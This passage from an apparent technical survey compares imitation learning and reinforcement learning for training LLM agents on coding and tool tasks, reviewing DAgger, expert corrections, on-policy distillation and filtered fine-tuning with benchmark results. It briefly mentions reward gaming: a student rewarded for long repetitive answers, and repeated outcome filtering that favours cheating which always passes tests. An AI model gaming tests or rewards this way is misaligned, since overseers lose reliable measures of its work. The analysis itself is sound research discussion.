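| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The scores are resolve rates on 466 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The other 34 would not run in the researchers' setup. DAgger led SFT by 6.4 points with the larger student and 4.4 with the smaller one. Shen and colleagues found that such scores typically vary by 1.2 points between runs, well below both gaps. The researchers had also kept only successful recordings for SFT, whereas DAgger, as they describe it, weights all the teacher's answers equally.

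We can learn much less from the comparison with GRPO. The researchers ran it on only 293 tasks, compared with 2,338 for the other methods, and the students began with few successes for it to reinforce. Cao and colleagues got a much larger gain from RL with a larger model and more tasks, so the half-point gain here is weak evidence of what RL can do.

Li and colleagues also checked whether DAgger reduced covariate shift. At several stages of training, they let the 4B student attempt 100 tasks and compared its probabilities with the teacher's at every token it wrote. Their measure, the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Under SFT, the divergence fell from 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to about 0.126 as the student trained on more recordings. Under DAgger, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there.

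The rise under SFT fits the theory, since more training on situations the teacher reached can make a student act less like the teacher in situations it reaches itself. The practical effect is less clear. On a sample of 100 benchmark tasks, the SFT student's score fell only from 20% to 19%, while DAgger's rose to 26%. SFT's clearer problem was that it stopped improving. The rise was also measured over the course of training, not over the turns of a task, so it doesn't show that errors build up within a run.

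### Letting the teacher finish the job

Lauffer and colleagues use a simpler procedure, which they call on-policy expert corrections. The student starts a task, and the teacher takes over at a random point in the first 30 turns. The teacher receives the student's history as if it were its own and continues to the end of the task. In one example, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug, and the teacher then found it, fixed it and tested the fix.

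The researchers kept only the attempts that passed the tests and trained the student only on the teacher's part of each. Their 32-billion-parameter student initially scored 31.2% on SWE-bench Verified.

| Further training of the 32B student | Resolve rate |
|---|---|
| 3,000 ordinary recordings | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 ordinary recordings | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 ordinary recordings | 40.0% |
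| As above, but also copying the student's own turns | 31.8% |
| As above, but keeping repetitive attempts | 36.4% |

A mixture that included corrections did better than a larger set of ordinary recordings, as we would expect if covariate shift was holding the student back. Almost all of the gain disappeared when the student also trained on its own turns from the same successful attempts, because its actions were poor examples to copy even though the situations it reached were useful practice.

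The results for repetitive attempts suggest that relying on tests alone to choose training data is risky. Some agents repeatedly read a file in small pieces but still fixed the bug. These attempts made up only 3.6% of the data, but leaving them in lowered performance by 3.6 points.

If recovery matters, we might also expect the student to learn more when the teacher takes over later, after more has gone wrong. Lauffer and colleagues found only weak support for this. They trained students on equal numbers of corrections that began in turns 0–6, 7–15 or 16–30, and the students scored 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6% respectively. These differences are within the usual variation between runs.

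### On-policy distillation and how it fails

On-policy distillation goes further, because the student takes every turn and the teacher only grades. For each token $y_t$ that the student writes after the text $s_t$, the score is

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_T$ gives the teacher's probability and $\pi_\theta$ the student's. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the student gives it 0.1, the score is about +1.6 and training makes the token more likely. If the numbers are the other way round, the score is −1.6 and training makes it less likely. The student therefore gets feedback on every token, in situations of its own making, without anyone checking whether it completed the task.

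Distillation can waste a lot of training on weak agents, because a student that goes wrong early produces a long, hopeless attempt and the teacher grades all of it. In tests by Li and colleagues, after about 3,000 training samples, the DAgger student solved 20% of the 100 benchmark tasks and the distilled student solved 13%. Under DAgger, the teacher took some of the turns, which kept more of the early attempts from going wrong.

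Two papers from autumn 2026 examine more basic failures. Both use written problems, mostly in mathematics, with no environment to act in, so their results may not fully apply to agents. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) treat the teacher as a hidden reward model, because training makes the student more likely to give whichever of its own answers the teacher prefers.

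In one successful run, a small student's accuracy on competition problems rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to its teacher's 39.3%. But after more sampling and a manual check of the solutions, Cui and colleagues found no problem that the trained student could solve and the original could not. The original student solved 73 problems at least once, and the trained student solved 65. This resembles what Yue and colleagues found for RL on similar problems, and it suggests that on-policy distillation also mainly makes existing skills more reliable.

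In another run, 99.4% of the student's answers after training ran until they hit the length limit, and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher almost never wrote like this, but it gave high scores to long, repetitive answers when the student wrote them. One likely reason is that repeated text is easy to predict, so a model gives it a high probability even if it is useless. A coding agent that keeps rereading the same file could get high scores for the same reason.

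Cui and colleagues reduced the problem by leaving out answers that hit the length limit, which raised average accuracy by about three points. Starting with some ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also helped. Even a good teacher can reward bad answers that it would never write itself, and the student produced fewer of these after SFT.

Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* that even when the teacher's advice is sensible, an action that works for the teacher may not work for a student that has to continue without it. Suppose an agent can either rewrite a function or patch one line. The student chooses each half the time and succeeds in 20% of its rewrites and 60% of its patches, so it succeeds 40% of the time overall. The teacher is good at rewriting and chooses it 80% of the time. If the student copies that preference but gets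 no better at rewriting, its success rate falls to 28%.

A small step towards the teacher's probabilities provably lowers the student's expected reward whenever the teacher tends to prefer actions from which the student does badly. One remedy is to check whether each answer was correct. If it was, the teacher's positive feedback on individual tokens gets more weight and its negative feedback gets less. If the answer was wrong, the weighting is reversed. This improved on standard distillation by 3.5 and 2.4 points on average for two students in mathematics, and by 1.6 points in programming. The gains are moderate, and they depend on an outcome reward, which standard distillation does not need.

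### What it means to need a live teacher

A developer can't use DAgger, expert corrections or on-policy distillation with a fixed collection of recordings, because a teacher has to respond to situations that arise only when the student acts. These methods therefore don't support the argument for imitation that anyone can download a set of trajectories and train on it. Like RL, they also require the student to act in live environments while it trains.

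But these methods don't necessarily bring back outcome rewards. DAgger and standard on-policy distillation can run without testing whether any task succeeded, so they can meet the stricter sense of "without outcome rewards", in which nobody rewards the student or selects its data by outcome. Lauffer and colleagues did select by outcome, but a developer using their procedure could skip that step.

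The choice of teacher also limits the choice of method. On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probability for each token, which companies with closed models often don't provide. DAgger needs only the teacher's answers, so the teacher can be a closed model or, in principle, a person. But a person would have to answer at every turn of thousands of attempts.

### Recordings that last for hours

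Most of these experiments use tasks that take tens of turns. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter model on much longer tasks. The main test was PaperBench, in which an agent must reproduce the work in a machine learning paper without seeing the original code. A judge model scores the result against a detailed list of requirements, with partial credit. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours.

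The recordings came from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and the researchers selected them partly by the judge's scores. Each recording was too long for the student's context, so the researchers cut it into overlapping pieces and began every piece with the task description and the part where Claude read the paper. The student could then learn from the late stages of a task while still seeing what the task was.

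| Stage of training | PaperBench score | Average turns | Average hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| General SFT | 38.6 | 115 | 1.5 |
| SFT on split recordings | 55.9 | 733 | 8.9 |
| RL with a six-hour limit per attempt | 62.6 | – | – |
| The teacher, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 69.8 | – | – |

Imitation alone closed more than half of the gap between the student and its teacher, and it kept the agent working productively for hundreds of turns. If an agent had a 1% chance per turn of making a mistake that ruined the run, only about one run in 1,600 would get through 733 turns without one. The scores include partial credit, so they can't be compared directly with that survival rate, but a score that rises by 17 points as runs get six times longer is hard to explain if errors spread unchecked.

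The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from splitting the recordings, because that stage also added thousands of new examples of the kind of task in the test. Liu and colleagues then gained another 6.7 points with RL, in stages that allowed two, four and six hours per attempt. They considered RL on complete tasks too slow to be feasible. On the longest tasks, the student could therefore learn from the teacher's recordings of late steps that its own RL attempts might never reach.

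Longer recordings don't always help. When Dang and colleagues raised their cutoff for recording length from 12,000 tokens to 16,000, the agent solved fewer different tasks, but its total successes were almost the same (111 and 110). The longer recordings made the agent more consistent on tasks it could already solve, and its successful runs grew from an average of 10.8 steps to 12.7.

They express the levelling-off as a bound with two parts. Longer recordings reduce the error from leaving the student's later behaviour undetermined but increase the error from covering varied late situations thinly. This agrees with the bracket test by Foster and colleagues and suggests that developers who want agents to work for longer will need more recordings as well as longer ones. The selection method of Dang and colleagues can make up for some of the shortage. Using half of the longer recordings, it raised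 the number of successes from 110 to 122 and cut training time by 23%.

The best test of compounding would compare the same student and teacher on tasks of increasing length to see whether the gap between them widens. The terminal tests by Wu and colleagues are a rough version of this. Their student scored 78% as much as its teacher on single tasks, but only about half as much in sessions of 5 to 15 requests, where the first failure ends the scoring. Compounding errors could explain the drop, but the scoring rule would produce a similar one even if the student became no less reliable as the session went on. A student that is 95% as reliable as its teacher on each request will complete only 60% as many runs of ten requests.

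There is little evidence on tasks that take a day or more. PaperBench comes closest, since reproducing a paper would probably take a researcher days, but it has only 20 papers, and an agent can score 56 without fully reproducing any of them. The agent also spent part of the nine hours waiting for experiments to finish. DAgger and expert corrections, the methods that deal most directly with compounding errors, have so far been shown to work on bug fixes that take at most about 80 turns.

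## Whether imitation or reinforcement learning carries over better to unfamiliar tasks

Covariate shift can cause an agent to fail even on the kind of task it trained on. Users also give agents tasks unlike any in the recordings, such as using a tool with different commands, working on a codebase in another language, or editing a spreadsheet when the agent trained on bug fixes. Many researchers expect RL to carry over to such tasks better than imitation does. If they are right, an agent trained by imitation may match an RL-trained agent on one benchmark and still do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

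This expectation mixes two questions. One is about transfer, whether training on some tasks makes an agent better at different ones. The other is about forgetting, whether the training damages skills the model already had, such as mathematics or following an unusual instruction. Some of the best-known experiments mainly measure forgetting, although people often cite them as evidence about transfer.

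### Changed rules in a card game and a city

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained an 11-billion-parameter model on two tasks and then changed the rules. One task was a card game in which the model had to write a formula that equals 24, using each of four playing cards once. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13. The other task was to follow written directions through city streets. The model trained on compass directions such as "northeast" and was tested on relative ones such as "slightly right". The prompt always stated the current rule, so a model that followed the prompt could adapt.

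Both methods started from the same checkpoint, which had already had some SFT because the original model's output rambled so much that RL had nothing to reward. The researchers then either continued with SFT or switched to RL, using the same amount of computation for each. In RL, a program checked each answer, and the model could revise it after seeing the result.

| Test with changed rules | Shared checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
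|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card scores are the share of games solved, and the navigation scores are the share of individual moves that were correct. RL improved every score, but by only 3 to 11 points. The gap between the methods is large mainly because SFT fell far below the shared starting point. Its drop from 81% to 1% on navigation seems to have happened more because the model kept answering in compass directions than because it failed to learn navigation.

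The researchers also changed how the tasks looked while keeping the rules the same. When the model trained on black cards and was tested on red ones, RL raised its score from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. When it trained on routes in New York and was tested in other cities around the world, RL raised its score from 16.7% to 77.8%, while SFT lowered it to 11.1%. These results are stronger evidence for RL, because a model can't fail these tests just by using the old commands. But SFT also did worse than RL on the card images under the training conditions, so part of that gap comes from how well each method learned the original game.

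Much of RL's advantage in the card game depended on letting the model revise its answers. RL raised the model's score under the new rule by 0.5 points with one try per game and by 6.0 points with up to ten. RL also couldn't repair a checkpoint that had received too much SFT, and the model went on applying the old rule.

### Fixed prompts and varied prompts

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, suspected that the training prompts were to blame. They used the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. A search program supplied about 4,000 correct moves on a small grid with one box. The commands in training were always "up", "down", "left" and "right", but the test renamed them, for example using "1" for up and "2" for down.

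After SFT on the moves alone, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters solved 98% of Sokoban puzzles with the familiar commands and none with the new ones. When the researchers told the model to answer in numbers but had the scoring program accept only the old words, it solved 93% of the puzzles. The model could still play Sokoban, but it ignored the line of the prompt that named the commands. That line had been identical in every training example, so the model could reach a low loss without using it.

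To fix this, the researchers gave the four commands new random names in every training example and explained them in the prompt. They also tried adding written reasoning to the answers. The table shows the share of puzzles the Qwen model solved.

| Training | Familiar commands | Numbers as commands | Random symbols | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 0% | 19% |
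| SFT, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 84% | 9% |
| SFT, reasoning | 100% | 80% | 22% | 28% |
| SFT, varied prompts and reasoning | 100% | 98% | 100% | 40% |
| RL | 90% | 69% | 55% | 10% |

Varied prompts almost eliminated the problem with renamed commands but didn't help with harder puzzles, for which the model needed examples of reasoning. The moves came from a search program, so imitation with varied prompts needed no RL-trained teacher. The reasoning came from another Qwen model that the researchers had first trained with RL on the same task, and they kept only its correct answers. The best result in the table is therefore another case in which imitation relied on RL.

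The experiment is convincing evidence that SFT doesn't have to memorise its instructions, but weaker evidence that SFT beats RL. In Sokoban, Lin and colleagues rewarded the RL model for choosing the same move as the search program, even though another move might have worked just as well. A Llama model trained this way solved only 43% of the familiar puzzles, so RL had not worked well even on the original task. The researchers list no RL run with varied prompts, and they chose the best checkpoint of each method partly by its scores on the changed tasks. On one of the hardest card-game tests, which used five cards instead of four, the RL-trained Llama model solved 37% of games and the best SFT version 23%.

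Recordings of agents often have the same weakness as the Sokoban data. If a developer collects them all in one scaffold, the tool names and instructions are the same in thousands of trajectories. An agent that learns from them might keep calling tools that don't exist in a new scaffold. Randomly renaming the tools in the recordings would be an easy precaution.

### One set of recordings, two ways to train

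Researchers at NVIDIA and UC Berkeley compared the two methods on more realistic agent tasks in *PivotRL* (2026). They trained a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model separately on four kinds of work, using the same recordings for SFT and for an unusual form of RL that works one turn at a time.

1. The researchers take the history before a recorded turn and have the model propose several next actions.
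2. A checker decides whether each proposal is an acceptable substitute for the recorded action. For terminal tasks, it asks whether the two commands are interchangeable. For bug fixing, it only asks whether the model chose the same kind of tool, such as searching or editing.
3. They keep the turns on which the original model sometimes passes and sometimes fails. About 71% of randomly chosen turns had the same result every time and would have taught the model nothing.
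4. They train on the remaining turns with GRPO, using the checker's verdict as the reward.

The reward therefore measures agreement with the teacher, and nobody checks during this training whether the agent completes the task. The table's first three columns of numbers show scores on the agent benchmark for each kind of work. The last two show the average change, in points, across seven tests of mathematics, programming, general knowledge and following instructions.

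| Kind of work | Before | SFT | Turn-level RL | Other skills after SFT | Other skills after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service with tools | 44.4% | 58.4% | 63.8% | −4.2 | +0.6 |
| Bug fixing | 19.1% | 37.4% | 32.7% | −6.1 | +0.9 |
| Terminal tasks | 5.4% | 13.8% | 20.0% | −29.1 | −0.8 |
| Web research | 2.5% | 1.5% | 11.3% | 0.0 | +0.5 |

Turn-level RL produced larger gains than SFT in three of the four cases and caused almost no forgetting. SFT did better on bug fixing, where the RL checker was especially crude. SFT did cause forgetting, but about three quarters of all the forgetting in the table comes from one run. In that run, the model's score on a mathematics competition fell from 86.0% to 21.6% after SFT on terminal tasks.

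The terminal recordings may explain this. They came from two models that act without reasoning at length, whereas the student does reason at length. Copying them could have taught the student to skip its reasoning, which would severely hurt its performance in a mathematics competition. Turn-level RL scored only the command, so the student could keep reasoning in its own way. If this explanation is right, recordings with reasoning closer in style to the student's would have caused much less damage.

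The source of the reward matters more than the label "RL" in judging whether imitation can replace outcome rewards. *PivotRL* shows that a model can learn from recordings and keep its other skills without ever being rewarded for completing a task. A developer who wants to avoid outcome rewards could use this method, although the terminal recordings came only from successful attempts. The seven outside tests measure forgetting, so they don't show whether an agent trained on terminal work would also get better at, say, web research.

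### Agents in environments they have never seen

Xi and colleagues trained agents with RL in one of five simple environments and tested them in the other four. The environments were an online shop, a search engine, a crafting game, a simulated household called ALFWorld, and a grid world called BabyAI. The table shows the change in score, in points, for a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Trained in | Same environment | Average of the other four |
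|---|---|---|
| Online shop | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| Search engine | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| Crafting game | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 |

The gains were large in the training environment and small elsewhere, though transfer was easier between similar environments. Training on the search engine raised the score in the online shop from 28.6% to 47.1%, apparently because the agent learned to search for key details instead of pasting in the whole request.

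Training in BabyAI instead lowered the shop score to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the available actions at every turn, and the researchers concluded that the agent had come to rely on the list. This resembles the problem with fixed prompts in Sokoban, but it arose under RL. Under either method, an agent can learn to depend on any feature that never changes in training.

RL transferred much better to harder tasks within an environment than to new environments. After an agent trained only on easy shopping tasks, its score on hard ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%. RL also caused little forgetting when an agent moved on to a new environment. After an agent learned to shop and then trained on the crafting game, its shopping score fell only from 86.5% to 86.3%. Xi and colleagues found that RL transfers weakly to new environments, but they trained no agents by SFT, so their results don't show whether imitation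 does better or worse.

In *TIER*, Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared SFT with three kinds of RL that differed only in the reward. They trained Qwen3-8B with each method on 1,240 examples in which a model has to choose and combine tools, such as looking up a flight and then checking the weather at its destination. They then tested it on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which uses different tools.

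| Training | BFCL overall | Conversations of several turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 33.4% |
| SFT | 61.5% | 19.3% |
| RL, reward for correct format and answer | 66.3% | 34.0% |
| RL, reward for matching a reference solution | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| RL, TIER reward | 68.9% | 39.1% |

Half of the TIER reward depends on the final answer. The rest depends on whether the tool calls are in a valid format, use tools and parameters that exist, and run without errors. Any sequence of calls that meets these conditions and leads to the right answer earns the full reward.

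SFT made the model slightly worse overall and much worse in longer conversations. The training examples contained no such conversations, so SFT may have taught the model to treat every request as a single exchange. But the RL versions trained on the same kind of single-turn tasks, and two of them avoided the decline.

The RL version that had to match a reference solution did far worse than SFT. When none of the available tools fitted a request, it recognised this in 0.8% of cases, compared with 79.1% before training. Kulkarni and colleagues blame the reward, which penalised correct solutions that differed from the reference. RL both succeeded and failed in this study with the same model and settings, so a general claim that "RL generalises" can't explain the difference.

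### From office work to code

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues at Surge AI, a company that sells training environments, tested transfer in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026). They trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, documents and web pages. Successful attempts typically took 30 to 40 turns. The model improved on two coding benchmarks, although none of the training tasks involved software engineering.

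| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New office tasks of the same kind | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon, a benchmark of varied tool use | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 44.9% | 47.7% |

The gain on SWE-bench Pro is about 42 of 731 tasks. The gain on Terminal-Bench 2 is only two or three of 89 tasks and could easily be due to chance. Toolathlon is a weaker test of transfer because the training environment reused some of its tools.

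The agent's way of working also changed. On SWE-bench Pro, the share of attempts in which it ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. It looked up the same information less often, and its fixes added an average of 112 lines instead of 416. Checking that a job is done is useful in both office work and coding, so this habit plausibly carried over.

But we can't tell from the study which training method produced the improvement. The model first imitated 3,000 high-scoring attempts by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, and then went through RL on the same tasks. Mehta and colleagues report scores only for the full procedure, which they ran once. SWE-Master was scored both after SFT and after RL, but on the same kind of bug fix it trained on, so its gain from RL doesn't show how well RL carries over to unfamiliar tasks like those in the office-task paper.

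According to a Surge AI blog post, the company also used new office tasks and three tool-use benchmarks, none of them about software engineering, to test models trained only by SFT or only by RL. In one task the post describes, the agent had to read four reports about a library's books, compare them with the catalogue, and write a list of changes to a file. The original model and the model trained only by SFT both found the right information but never wrote the file. After RL, the agent wrote the file and checked its contents. This suggests that RL taught the agent to finish its work, even though most of the attempts imitated in SFT must have been finished.

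The library task came from the same collection as the training tasks, so this example doesn't show transfer. According to the blog post, the reward did not explicitly encourage such changes. But according to the paper, low-scoring attempts earned a minimum reward for calling tools, using several different ones and ending normally, so the reward at least partly encouraged the agent to finish.

### Why RL might disturb a model less

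*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposes an explanation for forgetting. According to a summary by Lin and colleagues, SFT changes a model's output probabilities more than RL does when the model learns a new task, and it also causes more forgetting. The proposed reason is that RL trains on the model's own attempts. It can only reinforce actions the model already takes some of the time, so it tends to find a solution close to the original model. SFT trains the model towards the teacher's actions, however unlikely the model was to take them.

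*PivotRL* contains a theorem that makes this idea precise for a single turn. Let $\pi_0$ be the original model and $h$ the history before the turn. Suppose a set of actions $M$ is acceptable, and the original model chooses one of them with probability $\rho$. RL with a penalty for moving away from the original model raises this to some higher probability $q$, and the best policy is

$$\pi^*(a \mid h) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{q}{\rho}\,\pi_0(a \mid h) & \text{if } a \in M \\[2ex] \dfrac{1-q}{1-\rho}\,\pi_0(a \mid h) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

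All acceptable actions become more likely by one factor, and all others become less likely by another. Among policies that choose an acceptable action with probability $q$, the resulting policy is the closest to the original in KL divergence.

Suppose an agent needs to find a file. It uses one search command 20% of the time and another 10% of the time, and both work. The other 70% of the time, it opens the wrong file. If RL raises its success rate to 90%, the agent will use the first command 60% of the time and the second 30%, still in the ratio of two to one. Now suppose the teacher always used the second command. SFT might raise the probability of that command to 90% and lower that of the first to about 2%, so the agent almost stops using a method that worked. Its success rate is about the same as with RL, but its KL divergence from the original model is 1.76 instead of 0.79.

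The theorem covers only the turns that the model trains on, so it has limited bearing on forgetting. Performance on a mathematics problem, for example, depends on how changes to the model's shared parameters affect its behavior outside those turns, which the theorem doesn't address. Staying close to the original model can at most explain why an agent doesn't get worse in a new environment, not why it would improve.

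RL's failure to repair an overtrained checkpoint in the card game fits this explanation, since a method that stays close to its starting point will also preserve that starting point's faults. Lin and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by adding a penalty to SFT that kept the model near its original state. The penalty helped with renamed commands, but less than varied prompts did, and it sometimes reduced performance on familiar or harder puzzles.

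Other results show that training on the model's own attempts isn't enough. The RL version that collapsed in the *TIER* study used the model's own attempts and the same penalty for moving away as the successful version. *PivotRL* also reports that rewarding only exact copies of the recorded action was no better than SFT at preserving other skills, although its scores for that version come from the training domain. In both cases, the reward was too narrow. The reward has to accept more than one solution so that the model can solve a task in its own way.

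Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, offer a rival explanation based on the training data. GRPO learns only from examples with mixed results, so it effectively trains on those of medium difficulty, while SFT trains on all examples. To test whether this matters, they had models that read images attempt each training example eight times, then ran SFT separately on equally sized sets of easy, medium and hard examples.

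| SFT data for the 7-billion-parameter model | Ordinary photographs | Artistic versions of the same objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 57.3% |
| Easy (all eight attempts correct) | 79.2% | 59.4% |
| Medium (some correct) | 85.5% | 58.7% |
| Hard (none correct) | 85.3% | 43.3% |

The model learned to recognise photographs equally well from medium and hard examples, but only the hard ones made it worse at recognising artistic versions. Lu and colleagues report that SFT without the hard examples generalised better than RL. Choosing the data carefully may therefore give imitation much of the advantage that people attribute to RL.

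The two explanations are hard to separate. When a model always gets an example wrong, the correct answer is also far from anything it would produce itself, so removing such examples keeps the model closer to its starting point. Image recognition also differs greatly from agent work, where dropping the hard examples does more harm because a student most needs a teacher on the tasks it never solves.

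An experiment could separate the explanations by using SFT to train one copy of a model on the model's own successful attempts at a set of tasks, and another copy on a teacher's successful attempts at the same tasks. The difficulty would be identical, so any difference in forgetting would have to come from whose attempts were used. A third copy could learn the same tasks by RL. If it forgot at least as much as the first copy, the benefit would come from using the model's own attempts, and RL would add no further benefit.

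The experiment by Li, Shi and colleagues on terminal tasks met some of these conditions, since it compared RL with SFT on successful attempts by models from the student's own family. But it measured only terminal skills, so it can't settle the question of forgetting.

### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

A fair comparison of imitation and RL would start both from the same checkpoint and use the same tasks, with equally varied prompts and tool names. If one method trains on a single fixed prompt and the other on many, the result will mostly reflect the difference in prompts. The recordings should also suit the model being trained. A reasoning model should learn from recordings that contain reasoning, or the effect of imitation can't be separated from the effect of dropping the reasoning.

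The two agents should also perform equally well on the tasks they trained on before they are compared on unfamiliar ones. In the bug-fixing part of the *PivotRL* experiment, the SFT model forgot more than the reinforcement learning model but also scored higher on bug fixing, at 37.4% against 32.7%. An earlier SFT checkpoint that scored about 33% might have forgotten less. Researchers could save checkpoints throughout training and compare those with equal scores on the training tasks. They would have to choose the checkpoints without looking at results on the unfamiliar tasks, and repeat each run several times.

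To show what outcome rewards add, a comparison should include two versions of RL, one that rewards completing the task and one that rewards only agreement with the teacher. If both carried over equally well to unfamiliar tasks, RL's advantage over imitation would come from the model practicing the task itself rather than from outcome rewards. The teacher's training also matters, because a student that copies an RL-trained model may inherit whatever made that model adaptable.

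The tests should cover old skills and new agent environments separately. They should also include long tasks, which the controlled experiments have mostly left out. Xi and colleagues stopped their agents after 20 turns, and the Sokoban puzzles allowed at most 30 moves.

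## Whether keeping only successful trajectories is itself an outcome reward

Many of the students described so far never received a reward, but developers used test results to choose their training recordings. How close this comes to RL depends mainly on whether developers filter the student's own attempts or a teacher's.

### The student's own successes

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability $p$. Failures drop out of the policy gradient and each success counts in full, so

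$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = p \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) \;\middle|\; R(\tau) = 1\right]$$

The average on the right covers only the successful attempts, and SFT on those attempts would move the model in that direction. The factor $p$ changes the size of the step but not its direction. SFT on a model's own successes therefore starts out as a form of outcome-rewarded RL.

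SFT on successful trajectories matches RL exactly only for the first update. After that, RL trains on new attempts by the updated model, while SFT keeps training on the old recordings.

Everything the model learns from its own attempts also comes from the filter. Without it, the model would copy those attempts in the proportions it already makes them, and the average update would be zero. A student model can learn from a teacher's recordings even if no one has checked the results, because they contain actions the student would rarely take.

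### A teacher's successes

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show how much of the equivalence survives when a teacher makes the attempts. Let $\pi_T(\tau)$ be the probability that the teacher produces trajectory $\tau$, and $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ the probability that the student does. The student's success rate is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_T}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_T(\tau)}\, R(\tau)\right]$$

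The ratio corrects for using the teacher's attempts, so a trajectory that the student would produce twice as often counts double. This works only if the teacher could at least occasionally produce anything the student would. The next step uses the fact that $u \ge 1 + \log u$ for any positive number $u$. With the ratio in place of $u$, this gives

$$J(\theta) \ge c \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\tau \in \mathcal{D}^+}\big[\log \pi_\theta(\tau)\big] + C$$

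Here $\mathcal{D}^+$ is the set of successful recordings, $c$ is the teacher's success rate, and $C$ doesn't depend on the student. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) write out the proof line by line in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*. SFT on the successful recordings maximises the average on the right, so filtered imitation raises a lower bound on the student's success rate.

Raising a lower bound on the success rate doesn't guarantee that the success rate goes up. The two are equal when the student behaves exactly like the teacher, and the gap between them grows as the student's behaviour diverges from the teacher's. If the student is ten times as likely as the teacher to produce some successful fix, the ratio of their probabilities is 10, but the bound replaces it with 3.3. If the student is a tenth as likely, the ratio is 0.1 and the bound replaces it with −1.3. The bound therefore heavily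 penalises a student for neglecting one of the teacher's solutions, even if the student has another that works just as well.

Filtered SFT is a form of outcome reward because a test of the result decided which recordings to include, not because SFT can be written as RL. *GFT* (2026) rewrites SFT on an expert's demonstration as a policy gradient in which the model earns a reward of 1 only for reproducing the demonstration exactly. The update also divides by the model's probability of doing so, which gives unlikely demonstrations a very large weight. The derivation holds whether or not the demonstration succeeded, so in this form all SFT counts as RL.

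### What happens to the failures

If a model tries to fix a bug eight times and two attempts pass, filtered SFT trains on the two successes with a weight of 1 each and ignores the six failures. In GRPO, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets a weight of +1.73 and each failure gets a weight of −0.58.

| Attempts that pass | Filtered SFT, each success | GRPO, each success | GRPO, each failure |
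|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 7 of 8 | 1 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

Filtered SFT never directly makes the actions in a failed attempt less likely. When the model has already mastered a task and succeeds in all eight attempts, filtered SFT still trains on those attempts, while GRPO ignores them. If a developer keeps every success, much of the training may be on easy tasks.

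Discarding failures makes training more stable. SFT can gain only so much by raising the probability of a success, because that probability can't exceed 1. But a method that penalises failures can keep improving its objective by pushing their probability toward zero, which can ruin the model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes removing the failures as a simple way to avoid this. However, the model then stays closer to the policy that produced the data, which limits how much it can improve before it has to make new attempts.

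### Repeating the cycle

Qin and Springenberg illustrate the loss with a choice between two levers, one that always pays out and one that pays out half the time. The same numbers can describe an agent fixing bugs. In half of its attempts, the agent reproduces the bug first and always succeeds, and in the other half it guesses at a fix and succeeds half the time. Its overall success rate is 75%. Among its successes, attempts that reproduced the bug outnumber guesses by two to one, so a model that learns to copy the successes exactly will still guess a third of the time. Its success rate rises to 83%, but it would be 100% if the model never guessed.

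If the developer collects new attempts from the improved model and filters again, the ratio of careful attempts to guesses doubles to four to one, and success rises to 90%. Another round brings it to 94%. The model never trains on a failure, but failures still influence the result because discarding them reduces the share of guesses each time. Repeated filtering would also favour cheating that always passes the tests over honest work that passes half the time.

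Researchers call this cycle expert iteration. Early versions for language models include STaR (2022) and ReST (2023). Qin and Springenberg describe ReST as repeatedly optimising their bound. Expert iteration is a simple kind of outcome-rewarded RL because the model trains on its own attempts, selected by outcome, even though each round uses only the SFT loss.

Keeping only successful trajectories may be less effective than other kinds of outcome reward. *Agent Q* (2024) reports that such methods tend to do worse than standard RL, particularly on reasoning. *CUA-Master* (2026) trains computer-using agents with several rounds of SFT on a growing collection of verified trajectories, then adds RL, with rewards from automatic checks of the result, to get past a plateau.

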